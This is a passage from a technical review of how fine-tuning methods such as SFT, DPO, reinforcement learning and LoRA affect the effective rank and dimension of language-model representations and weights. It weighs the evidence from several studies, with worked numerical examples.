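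This baseline doesn't show whether another fine-tuning run would change the same layers. To find out, a researcher has to fine-tune again with different random seeds, choose the layers of interest from the first run, and test them only in the other runs. In the time-series study, ten adjacent layers gained rank, and a second run could show whether the same ten gain rank again.

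## What have studies found when they measured representations before and after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning has raised measures of dimension in some studies and lowered them in others. In one case, a model's success rate doubled while its effective rank hardly changed. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Training | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT of Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | Last layer, last token, web text | Effective rank rose |
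| DPO after that SFT | SFT model | Same | Effective rank rose |
| Reinforcement learning after that DPO | DPO model | Same | Effective rank fell |
| Reinforcement learning of a web agent, best run | SFT agent | Layer 35, stored agent states | Effective rank 6.9 → 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning of a web agent, learning rate too high | SFT agent | Same | Effective rank about 9 → about 1 |
| Image classifier, from 98 classes to two | Pretrained classifier | Last layer, images | Participation ratio fell |
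| Language model with low-rank adapters | Model before fine-tuning | Outputs of weight matrices, summed over layers | Effective rank rose |
| SFT of language models | Models given examples in the prompt | Hidden representations during a task | Intrinsic dimension lower with SFT |

### One model after three kinds of training

Li and colleagues compared training methods within one series of models, Tülu 3.1. The Allen Institute for AI started from Llama-3.1-8B and applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Li and colleagues ran the same 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints from every stage. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT, rose again during DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

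They also measured how quickly the spectrum decays. In many language models the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

so a smaller α means a flatter spectrum. The exponent fell during SFT and DPO and rose during reinforcement learning, as the changes in effective rank would suggest. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions followed the law exactly, lowering α from 1 to 0.8 would raise its effective rank from about 430 to about 1,320. All 4,096 directions would have some variance both times.

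Because α and effective rank are both calculated from the eigenvalues, their agreement doesn't show which directions changed. The rise in effective rank during SFT could be an expansion or a relocation that spread variance more evenly over the old directions. The fall during reinforcement learning could be a contraction, a relocation towards the strongest directions, or the appearance of one very strong new direction. Replacement could have accompanied any of these changes.

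Li and colleagues suggest that SFT expands the representation because the model memorises particular instructions, which would make it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints from several points in OLMo-2-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on about 161,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank. After fine-tuning, they had a lower loss on held-out conversations of the same kind but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different instruction dataset. The model fine-tuned from a later checkpoint also won 9% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, while the one from an earlier checkpoint won 14%. However, the experiment compares starting points, and longer pretraining changes much more than effective rank, so it doesn't show that the rise in effective rank during SFT reflects memorisation.

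For DPO, they point to a similarity with contrastive learning, which trains a model to score one example above another. If r₁ is the model's score for the better answer and r₂ its score for the worse one, the DPO loss is

−ln[e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))],

which is a contrastive loss with a single negative example. Contrastive training of image models tends to raise effective rank as the network learns features that separate the examples. The analogy makes a rise during DPO unsurprising, but the paper doesn't test whether the same mechanism causes it.

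The fall during reinforcement learning coincided with a loss of variety in the model's answers. The researchers used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On a set of competition maths problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning improved pass@16 but worsened pass@256. This can happen when training makes the model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a model initially has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises one chance to 50% and lowers the other to zero. The average pass@16 rises from 28% to 50%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

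A narrower representation might explain the narrower range of answers, but the researchers measured effective rank on web text and the range of answers on maths problems. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Another of their experiments does show that weak directions matter to a model's output. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's representation, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing would achieve. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. This is a reason to use effective rank, which is more sensitive to weak directions than the participation ratio is, although the experiment used pretrained models rather than fine-tuned ones.

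### Different outcomes from one reinforcement learning method

Gan and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could determine whether training lowered effective rank or left it intact. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that can operate web pages, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Before GRPO, an agent already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) succeeded in 49.1% of 55 attempts at eleven simple web tasks.

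At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the agent solved 52.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, success fell to 33.3%, and the effective rank of layer 35 dropped from about 9 to nearly 1, while earlier layers kept theirs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the agent solved nothing and its most probable next token no longer matched the SFT model's on any of the stored states, yet the effective rank of layer 35 was at or above its original value.

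An effective rank close to 1 means that one direction holds nearly all the variance. A drop to that level after fine-tuning could mean that the other directions lost variance, but they may have kept all of it while one direction grew much larger.

To find which weights caused the failure, the researchers restored one group of weights at a time to its values before GRPO. They tested each version on tasks of intermediate difficulty, of which the original agent had solved 37% and the damaged agent 11%. Restoring the attention weights raised success to 37%, and restoring the MLP weights raised it to 40%. Restoring the embeddings raised it only to 14%, although these weights had changed the most during training. As a noise baseline, they restored random groups of weights with a matching number of parameters. Success averaged 19% and was at or below 23% in 95% of these trials.

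These grafts give causal evidence about the weights, but they don't show that the drop in effective rank caused the failure, because restoring an entire attention or MLP group changes everything those weights compute. In the agent that failed completely, restoring any single group barely helped, but restoring all of them together brought back the original performance.

GRPO improved the agent on ten other tasks, which the researchers chose because randomly sampling actions succeeded more often than always taking the most probable one. In the best run, success rose from 20% to 42% and effective rank rose from 6.9 to 7.1. In a run that got worse, success fell to 12% and effective rank fell to 3.2. Gan and colleagues interpret these results as showing that rank and capability move together. The fall in rank supports this interpretation better than the rise, which is only 3% and comes from single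 checkpoints.

The stored states were the same for every model, but effective rank alone can't show whether the successful agent still used the same directions or had replaced some of them.

### When fine-tuning keeps inherited dimensions

Measuring shared dimensions along with the participation ratio is more informative than the participation ratio alone. Anguita and colleagues measured both to test a theory of when fine-tuning reuses what a network learned in pretraining.

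Their theoretical model, a diagonal linear network, multiplies each input coordinate by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient depends on products of first-layer and second-layer weights. Fine-tuning starts with the first-layer weights from pretraining and resets the second-layer weights to a common size γ. Many sets of coefficients can fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and the researchers prove that training finds the set with the lowest total penalty. If coordinate i had coefficient bᵢ after pretraining, and fine-tuning gives it a small coefficient βᵢ, its penalty is approximately

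βᵢ² / (2sᵢ), where sᵢ = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (bᵢ/c)²)) + γ².

Here c is the overall scale of the weights at the start of pretraining, and λ, between −1 and 1, measures how large the first layer's initial weights are relative to the second's. A larger pretraining coefficient on coordinate i makes sᵢ larger, so reusing that coordinate incurs a smaller penalty than starting to use a new one.

The size of this preference depends on the initial weights. With c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the exact formula gives a coefficient of 1 a penalty of 0.23 if the coordinate's pretraining coefficient was also 1, and 2.95 if pretraining didn't use the coordinate. Raising γ to 10 makes both penalties about 0.005, so the preference for inherited coordinates disappears. A large c has a similar effect. When λ is close to −1 and γ is zero, training favours solutions with few coordinates, with little preference for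 old coordinates over new ones.

The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning contracts a representation only when the initial weights favour both inherited coordinates and solutions that use few of them. The participation ratio should then fall, and the number of shared dimensions should be close to the participation ratio after fine-tuning, because nearly all the remaining dimensions are inherited.

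The researchers looked for this pattern in ResNet-18, an image classifier, with repeated random choices of the 98 pretraining classes and two fine-tuning classes. They varied the initial weights in four ways:

- scaling the early part of the network relative to the rest before pretraining;
- scaling every weight before pretraining;
- scaling only the final classification layer before fine-tuning;
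- scaling every weight before fine-tuning.

As each scale decreased, the predicted pattern appeared in the network's last layer, though more clearly for some settings than others. The paper doesn't claim the same pattern for earlier layers.

The number of classes is a plausible reason for much of the contraction. If a classifier maps every image in a class to one point and places the points at equal distances from each other, the representations of 98 classes vary along 97 directions, and those of two classes vary along only one. The researchers also varied the task, but in those experiments they measured performance instead of dimension. They fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, which resemble the pretraining images less, and also tried a 60/40 class split and a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Some of the arithmetic tasks used moduli whose prime factors hadn't occurred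 in pretraining. These were noticeably harder for the transformer and would have been a good place to look for new dimensions.

This design can detect contraction, and it can detect expansion or replacement when the new dimensions carry different information about the inputs. If the researchers used ENSD in its standard form, which compares inputs, the design can't detect old information moving to new directions.

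### Adapters that start in little-used directions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tried to make fine-tuning use directions that a language model had neglected. Ordinary LoRA sets its matrix A to random numbers and B to zero, so the adapter initially adds nothing. Astra first records a weight matrix's outputs on 64 training examples and finds the r principal directions with the least variance. If those directions form the columns of Q, and W is the pretrained matrix, it sets

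B = Q and A = QᵀW.

It also subtracts BA from the frozen weights, so the model's output doesn't change at the start. Training then adjusts A and B.

The paper compares the effective rank of the outputs of several kinds of weight matrix, including the query, key and value matrices in attention, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA and Astra. For each kind of matrix, it adds up the effective ranks across all layers. Both methods raised the total, and Astra raised it more.

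The starting point makes such a rise likely, because changes to A initially affect only directions with very little variance. But training also changes B, so the adapter can later affect other directions. Because the comparison doesn't track which directions gained variance, the result could reflect expansion, more even use of the old directions, or replacement of the old directions by new ones with more equal variances.

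Summing across layers also hides which layers changed, and the effective rank of the weight matrices' outputs can rise without a rise in the effective rank of the residual stream.

Starting from weak directions seemed to help performance. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned using Astra with an adapter rank of 128, solved 55.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. It solved 40.7% when the adapter started from the directions with the most variance and 42.8% when it started from the lower quartile, so nearly all the benefit came from the very weakest directions. The results table gives random and upper-quartile directions identical scores on two different tests, which may be a copying error. The GSM8K scores are evidence that the starting directions matter, but not that a higher effective rank caused the improvement.

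### Why some values rise and others fall

A simple rule explains how similar amounts of training could have opposite effects. Suppose fine-tuning adds a small amount of variance, δ, along a principal direction that already holds a share p of the total variance T. If H is the entropy of the spectrum, the entropy changes by approximately

(δ/T)(−ln p − H).

This is positive when p is less than e^(−H), or 1/(effective rank). Adding variance to a direction therefore raises effective rank if the direction's share is below that threshold and lowers it if the share is above. The same rule holds for the participation ratio, with 1/(participation ratio) as the threshold.

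For a spectrum with an effective rank of 20 and a participation ratio of 4, the thresholds are 5% for effective rank and 25% for participation ratio. Strengthening a direction with a 1% share raises both measures, and strengthening one with a 50% share lowers both. Strengthening one with a 10% share raises the participation ratio but lowers effective rank, so two researchers using different measures could report opposite results from the same activations.

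The training objective affects which directions gain variance, but it doesn't determine whether the dimension of the representations rises or falls. Li and colleagues found that during pretraining, effective rank first collapsed, then grew by a factor of two to three, and then declined, although the objective was next-token prediction throughout. They reproduced the growth and decline in a small linear model, which first learned to separate the common classes and later reused the dominant directions to separate the rare ones. The decline disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the model had at least as many dimensions as classes. The effect of fine-tuning could similarly depend on how long it lasts and how much the base model has already learned.

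The studies also measured representations on different inputs. Li and colleagues used web text for every training stage, including reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiable answers to problems such as maths, so a change limited to those problems would be hard to detect. Gan and colleagues used states from the web tasks themselves, which makes a change on those tasks easier to detect, but the change may not extend to anything else the model does.

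Whether effective rank rises or falls can also depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose it is 100 in the base model, 120 after SFT, 130 after DPO and 115 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has lowered it by 12% from the DPO model, but the finished model is still 15% above the base model. It would be fair to say both that reinforcement learning contracts the representation and that post-training expands it.

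Janapati and Ji compared SFT with in-context learning, in which a model sees solved examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Intrinsic dimension was consistently higher with in-context learning, but this doesn't mean that SFT lowered it. For example, if the original model had a value of 10 without examples, SFT could raise it to 12 and in-context learning to 15. The two methods also use different prompts, so the difference reflects the inputs as well as the weights. A higher intrinsic dimension also doesn't show that the representation extends into new directions.

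Sample size is less likely to explain the opposite signs. If a study uses the same number of inputs before and after fine-tuning, the bias from a small sample makes the change in participation ratio look smaller but doesn't reverse its sign. Random variation can reverse the sign when the true change is small.

### Which results conflict

The fall in the participation ratio of image classifiers doesn't contradict the rise in effective rank with LoRA, because the networks, inputs, tasks and measures were all different.

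The two reinforcement learning studies are more alike. Both computed effective rank from covariance eigenvalues near the end of a language model, and both used rewards that a program could check. Effective rank fell steadily in the Tülu model but hardly changed in the web agent's best run, so reinforcement learning can succeed without lowering effective rank much. We don't know whether the two models would still differ on the same inputs.

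Continued next-token training raised effective rank in the Tülu model, while in the time-series study it lowered the average effective rank across layers, even on ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always expand a language model's representations. But the time-series model was trained on reused tokens, which is unusual, so it is a poor guide to ordinary instruction tuning.

The clearest disagreement is between two models in the web-agent study. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that lowered late-layer effective rank also damaged performance. At the same learning rates, effective rank in the 8-billion-parameter model fell to about 2, yet the model's most probable next token still matched the original model's in 78–95% of the stored states. Its predictions changed drastically only at the highest learning rate, where its effective rank was high. Both models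 were trained and measured the same way, so Gan and colleagues claim only for the smaller model that effective rank tracks capability.

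## Can the rank of the weights stand in for the dimension of the representations?

The effective rank of a model's weights does not determine the dimension of its representations, because the representations also depend on the inputs, and because effective rank is computed from singular values, which omit the directions of the weights. Some papers still use the effective rank of the weights, or of the weight update, as evidence of how much fine-tuning changed a model, because weights are much easier to compare than representations. Comparing weights requires only the two models' files, while comparing representations also requires choosing texts, recording activations and correcting for sample size.

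### From weights to representations

If a matrix W receives inputs with covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ. Suppose W stretches one input direction by 10 and a second by 1, and the inputs have variance 1 along the first and 100 along the second. Both output directions then have variance 100, so the effective rank of the output is 2. If fine-tuning changes W so that it stretches the second direction by 10 and the first by 1, the output variances become 10,000 and 1, and the effective rank drops to almost 1. The singular values of W are 10 and 1 before and after fine-tuning, so every rank measure of W stays the same.

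A LoRA adapter can only add combinations of the r columns of B to a matrix's output, so the output's ordinary rank can rise by at most r. Its effective rank can rise by more than r. In the earlier example with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, a rank-one adapter that cancels the high-variance direction raises the effective rank from 20 to 100.

The limit also stops applying after the next nonlinear function. Suppose an MLP has 50 neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. Neuron k receives sₖ − 10, where the signals sₖ are independent and have variance 1, so none of the neurons is ever active. A rank-one adapter can add 15 to the input of all 50 neurons if its own input vectors share a constant component. Each neuron then receives sₖ + 5 and almost always passes its signal on. Because the adapter adds the same vector for every text, the covariance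 at the output of the matrix it modifies doesn't change, but the neurons' outputs now vary in 50 new directions.

Conversely, the changes a full-rank update makes to the outputs may vary along only a few directions. If the inputs to a 4,096-wide matrix vary along only twenty directions, these changes vary along at most twenty, whatever the rank of ΔW. For a random update, those twenty input directions account for about 0.5% of its squared Frobenius norm, and the rest doesn't affect how the outputs vary.

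The largest singular values of the update do not necessarily matter most, because a component's effect also depends on the variance of the input direction it acts on. A component with singular value 1 that acts on a direction of variance 0.01 adds a variance of 0.01 to the output. A component with singular value 0.1 that acts on a direction of variance 100 adds a variance of 1.

A researcher can allow for this by recording ΔWx over a set of texts and measuring the spectrum of those vectors. This requires activations, so it is less convenient than working with weights alone.

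### An unchanged rank after post-training

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Later training mainly teaches it which style and format to answer in. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, looked for evidence of this in the weights. They compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and computed the effective rank of the weight matrices in three layers of each. (They used the version with unsquared singular values.)

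The two models in each pair had nearly identical values. In one layer of Qwen3-14B, for example, the matrix that produces the attention keys had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. Across all the matrices, effective rank averaged about 85% of the maximum. Wu and colleagues conclude that post-training hardly changes the effective dimension of the weights. They also infer that it largely preserves the subspaces spanned by the singular vectors, and therefore the knowledge from pretraining. They take this as support for the hypothesis.

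Effective rank can't establish that the subspaces stayed much the same, because rotating W would change its output directions but not its effective rank. They may have, but showing that requires comparing the singular vectors.

### Random updates of the same size

Altaf repeated the measurement on two of the seven pairs and got the same result. Post-training changed the average effective rank of the weights by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. To see how much a random update would have changed it, he drew a matrix of random numbers for each attention and MLP matrix, scaled it to the size of the real update and added it to the base weights.

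In all seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that he tested this way, the random updates also changed the effective rank by 0.5% or less. The real updates were 1–13% as large as the weights, and updates that small barely change most singular values. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W can't move any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B, with accuracy on the school maths questions of GSM8K.

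| Weights | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Base plus update with the real singular values in random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model (base plus real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

A second random draw gave 4.8%. The update in the third row has exactly the same singular values as the real one, so its effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are also the same, and only its directions differ. The real update produced a working assistant and the other destroyed most of the model's ability at maths, so no measure computed from an update's singular values could have distinguished them.

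The first and last rows are harder to compare because each model answered in its own prompt format. When Altaf gave the base model's prompt to the base weights plus the real update, accuracy was only 19.9%. Much of that drop came from long, chat-style answers that hit the length limit. Of the answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7–8% for the random updates. With the prompt format held fixed, adding a random update to the instruction-tuned model lowered its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%.

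The real updates changed the effective rank less than the random ones, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8, so post-training has some structure that noise lacks, but no one could tell this from the 0.13% alone. Altaf claims only that we can't tell from an unchanged effective rank whether post-training is deep. His damage test covers one model and one task, and he measured no activations, so it doesn't show how the random updates changed the dimension of the representations.

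### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models, aiming to recover some of the base model's variety of answers. They split the weight update into its singular directions, kept the strongest ones, and shrank or removed the rest. The update's effective rank determined how many they kept. Average scores over five benchmarks rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Qwen3-0.6B gained the most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

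On GSM8K, this edit helped less than a cruder one, the opposite of what we would expect if the effective rank of the update separated its useful directions from its useless ones. Altaf found that in Qwen3-0.6B the cutoff keeps 83% of the directions, which hold 98.9% of the update's squared size, so the edit changes very little. The recommended setting changed accuracy by 0.0 points (95% interval −0.8 to +0.8), while multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, without choosing any directions, raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

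On GPQA-Diamond, none of the three settings he tried had a clear effect. His prompts and answer limits differed from Wu and colleagues', and his intervals don't rule out a gain of one to three points. Uniform shrinking seemed to lower accuracy on this benchmark, so it isn't a better edit in general. But neither test supports using effective rank as the cutoff.

### The rank of the update itself

Measuring the weight update instead of the full matrix prevents the large pretrained weights from hiding the change, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of measure. Altaf compared the supervised fine-tuning update of Qwen2.5-0.5B with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The values below are percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

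| Measure | Update | Noise | Gap below noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.6% |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 84.6% |
| Directions holding 90% of squared size | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 59.0% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 17.8% |

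Fine-tuning is almost indistinguishable from noise by the first measure but far more concentrated by the last. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The first result also depends on an arbitrary threshold for counting singular values. Raising that threshold from 1% to 10% of the largest value widens the gap between fine-tuning and noise from 2% to 18%.

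The difference between two models' weights can be more concentrated than noise even when it doesn't come from fine-tuning. The base model that the Allen Institute for AI lists for OLMo 2 1B is unrelated to the fine-tuned checkpoint, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The actual base model was a different checkpoint, with a similarity of 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% of the real update, so a researcher who used the wrong base model would have got a plausible number with no sign of the mistake.

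Altaf therefore added a second kind of control, fine-tuning on data that teaches something else. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same number of tokens of instruction answers, Wikipedia articles and Python code. The stable ranks of the three updates did not clearly differ, at 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. In SmolLM2-360M, a small open model from Hugging Face, the kind of data mattered. Code gave 3.4%, instructions 2.5% and Wikipedia 2.0%, so instruction tuning still fell between the two ordinary kinds of text. Repeating each run with a new random seed barely changed these values. Altaf has no explanation for why the most concentrated updates in both models came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order, which teaches little beyond how common each word is.

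He tested preference training in a similar way. One DPO run used 10,000 pairs of answers, and another used the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of them, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Their updates had stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5%. The overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of the two updates was 0.27, where 1 means identical subspaces, compared with 0.28 for two DPO runs with the correct labels and different seeds. The preferences therefore had little effect on the update's stable rank or strongest directions, at least at this modest strength of training.

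The directions of the weight update depended on the training data more than its rank did. In SmolLM2, the subspaces of two runs overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 when the runs used the same kind of data, and by 0.12 to 0.13 when they used different kinds. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02. An update's singular vectors are therefore more useful to check first than its singular values for finding out what the model learned.

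Rounding can also distort the measured rank of a weight update. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that discards changes too small for its precision. The rounding errors add many tiny singular values, which can make a small update look nearly full-rank. In Altaf's first runs, which trained in this format, 77–98% of the weights never changed. The problem is milder in the released OLMo 2 checkpoints, where 39% of the weights are identical before and after DPO and 52% are identical before and after reinforcement learning.

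These results come from a single independent researcher. He measured released models of up to 8 billion parameters, but his controlled training runs used models of 0.36 and 0.5 billion parameters, and his swapped-label test used only one of those two.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, took the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned weight matrix and computed each one's cosine similarity to every singular vector of the pretrained matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity was below a threshold.

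They studied RoBERTa on six classification tasks, and Llama 2 7B mainly on code and maths. Models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. In Llama 2, intruders appeared with adapter ranks up to 256, but not in a maths model with an adapter rank of 2,048. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing vectors. This is better evidence for the preserved subspaces that Wu and colleagues inferred from effective rank, though it applies only to the strongest vectors and to fully fine-tuned models.

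The RoBERTa models reached similar accuracy with either method, so the intruders didn't seem necessary for the task. To test their effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ and left the rest of the update unchanged. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, setting λ to 0.7 reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, by 33% without changing accuracy. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, setting λ to 0.3 also reduced forgetting by 33% but lowered accuracy by 0.1%. As a control, they shrank a neighbouring pretrained singular vector of similar strength in RoBERTa, and forgetting increased.

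This is causal evidence that certain directions in the weights matter, and the rank of the update would not have identified them. In RoBERTa, full fine-tuning gave updates with an effective rank above 400, while adapters of rank 768 gave updates with an effective rank above 100 for one common choice of the scaling constant α and below 50 for another. The researchers found that effective rank wasn't enough to explain the differences in behaviour between the two methods.

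An intruder dimension also doesn't necessarily replace an old direction or expand the space. The singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix already span the whole space, so every intruder is a mixture of old vectors. With a threshold of 0.5, an equal mixture of five old vectors counts as an intruder, because its cosine with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If all five were strong, the intruder would lie entirely inside the subspace that the strong vectors span. Summing its squared cosines with the five would reveal this, because the total is 1. An intruder with input vector v and output vector u adds variance to the representation along u only if the inputs vary along v.

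### Reinforcement learning inside the old singular directions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, argue that the useful part of a reinforcement learning update lies mostly in the base model's own singular directions. They take the strongest part of the update, ΔWₖ, and project it onto the base matrix's left and right singular vectors, U and V:

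M = UᵀΔWₖV, and the edited weights are W + UMVᵀ.

They then test whether the edited model keeps the gains from training. The table gives average accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, with 32 attempts at each.

| Model size | Rank kept | Before reinforcement learning | After | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1% | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% |
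| 4 billion | 10% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 32 billion | 1% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| 7 billion, no earlier reasoning training | 30% | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% |

The edited models keep most of the improvement. The paper reports a figure of over 99%, but it compares final scores. As a share of the gain, the 32-billion-parameter model kept 87%, and the 4-billion-parameter model kept only 75% on the 2025 competition. For each model, the researchers also tried several ranks and reported the smallest that preserved performance, which makes the results look somewhat more compact than a rank chosen in advance would.

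This result is more surprising if the projection uses few of the base model's singular vectors. If it keeps 1% of them on each side, a random update would retain only 0.01% of its squared size, so preserving the gains would be strong evidence that the update is aligned with the base model. The algorithm specifies the top k vectors, but k is probably much larger than 1% of the total, because the reported M contains 9.0 million numbers for the smallest model and would need fewer than 100,000 at 1%. If the projection uses all the singular vectors, it removes nothing from a full-rank square matrix, and for those matrices the result shows only that the strongest part of the update is enough. Zhang and colleagues report that versions without the projection did worse, so it probably has some effect.

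Even an update confined to the old singular directions can make one of them carry a new signal. A diagonal entry of M strengthens or weakens the existing link between an input direction and its usual output direction, but an off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to a different output direction. Such an update can also take the representation outside its base subspace, because the singular directions of a weight matrix differ from the principal directions of its outputs unless the inputs vary equally in every direction.

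After more than 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the projected version of one model scored about 43% on AIME 2024, below the full model's score. Projection also worked less well when reinforcement learning on code started directly from a base model than when it followed supervised fine-tuning on code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from a base model has to teach new conventions, such as code formatting, while after fine-tuning it mostly reorganises what the model has already learned.

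### One direct comparison of the two ranks

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of both weights and representations. They trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero during training). They focused on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final layer's vector into a score for each possible next token.

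The effective rank of this matrix had little correlation with the effective rank of the final-layer representations at the last token. The matrix's effective rank changed considerably with the training settings. Larger batches raised it and weaker weight decay lowered it, often with no matching change in performance. The effective rank of the representations stayed nearly constant across the same settings, which by itself would make a strong correlation unlikely.

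Effective rank also predicted fine-tuning results poorly. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Python code, the best ones tended to have an unembedding matrix with a high effective rank, but many models with an equal or higher effective rank did much worse. Effective rank was also largely independent of how well the fine-tuned models still predicted pretraining text.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the comparison is between models with different pretraining, not between one model before and after fine-tuning. The unembedding matrix is applied to the final representation after it has been computed. The attention and MLP output matrices help produce that representation, so their ranks might track its dimension more closely.

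## Does a flat value show that no new pathway formed?

A flat value is weak evidence that no new pathway formed, though it can be good evidence that training didn't add many strong new directions. To get from a flat value to the absence of a new pathway, a researcher needs three premises:

- The measurement would have detected a change in dimension of the size that matters.
- If the model had started using new directions, its dimension would have risen.
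- If a new pathway had formed, the model would have started using new directions.

Too few inputs, or inputs that rarely trigger the new behaviour, can hide a real change in dimension. A researcher can test for that. But a new pathway can form without a new direction, and even a new direction doesn't always raise the dimension, so a flat value doesn't rule out a new pathway even with unlimited inputs at the right layer.

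A flat value can miss a new pathway most simply when that pathway replaces an old one, since this can leave the whole spectrum unchanged. The dimension can also stay high when behaviour changes greatly, as it did in the web agent that Gan and colleagues trained until it could no longer solve any task.

### Compensation

Fine-tuning can also keep every old direction, add new ones, and still leave the value flat because another change offsets the rise. Take the earlier spectrum with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, and add ten new directions of variance 1. If the dominant eigenvalue grows from 100 to 110.1 at the same time, the participation ratio is

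(110.1 + 110)² / (110.1² + 110) = 3.96,

exactly what it was before.

| Spectrum | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One direction of 100, a hundred of 1 | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| Ten new directions of 1 | 23.4 | 4.36 |
| Ten new directions of 1, dominant one grows to 110.1 | 21.0 | 3.96 |
| Ten new directions of 1, dominant one grows to 114.5 | 20.0 | 3.81 |
| Ten new directions of 2.4, the hundred old ones shrink to 0.76 | 20.0 | 3.95 |

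Effective rank still rises by about 5% when the dominant eigenvalue reaches 110.1, so someone who reports both measures might notice the change. But in the last row, both measures are flat and the total variance is still 200. The model has ten new directions, each about three times as strong as one of the hundred weaker old ones. The outside share would reveal them, because 12% of the variance lies outside the old directions.

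The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, since researchers usually call a value flat if it changes by only a few percent. With ten new directions of variance 1, the participation ratio stays within 2% of its old value if the dominant eigenvalue grows by 8% to 12%. But we know of no reason why the two changes should match, so cancellation more plausibly explains a flat value at one layer than flat values at every layer.

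### New pathways in old directions

A layer may be able to represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition, and it works best when few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. If they vary independently with variance 1, the plane has a variance of 1.5 in every direction, and both measures equal 2. Two perpendicular features with equal variance would also give 2. When a layer's activations vary equally in every direction of a subspace, both measures are at their maximum for that subspace, so adding more features within it cannot raise them.

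Fine-tuning can also create a pathway through attention without adding a new direction. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and copies information mainly from the tokens that match best. Suppose two positions in a prompt each hold a signal of variance 1 along the same direction, and a head copies the signal from the first. If fine-tuning changes the head's query weights so that it copies from the second instead, the answer depends on a different part of the prompt, but the head's output still varies along the same direction with variance 1.

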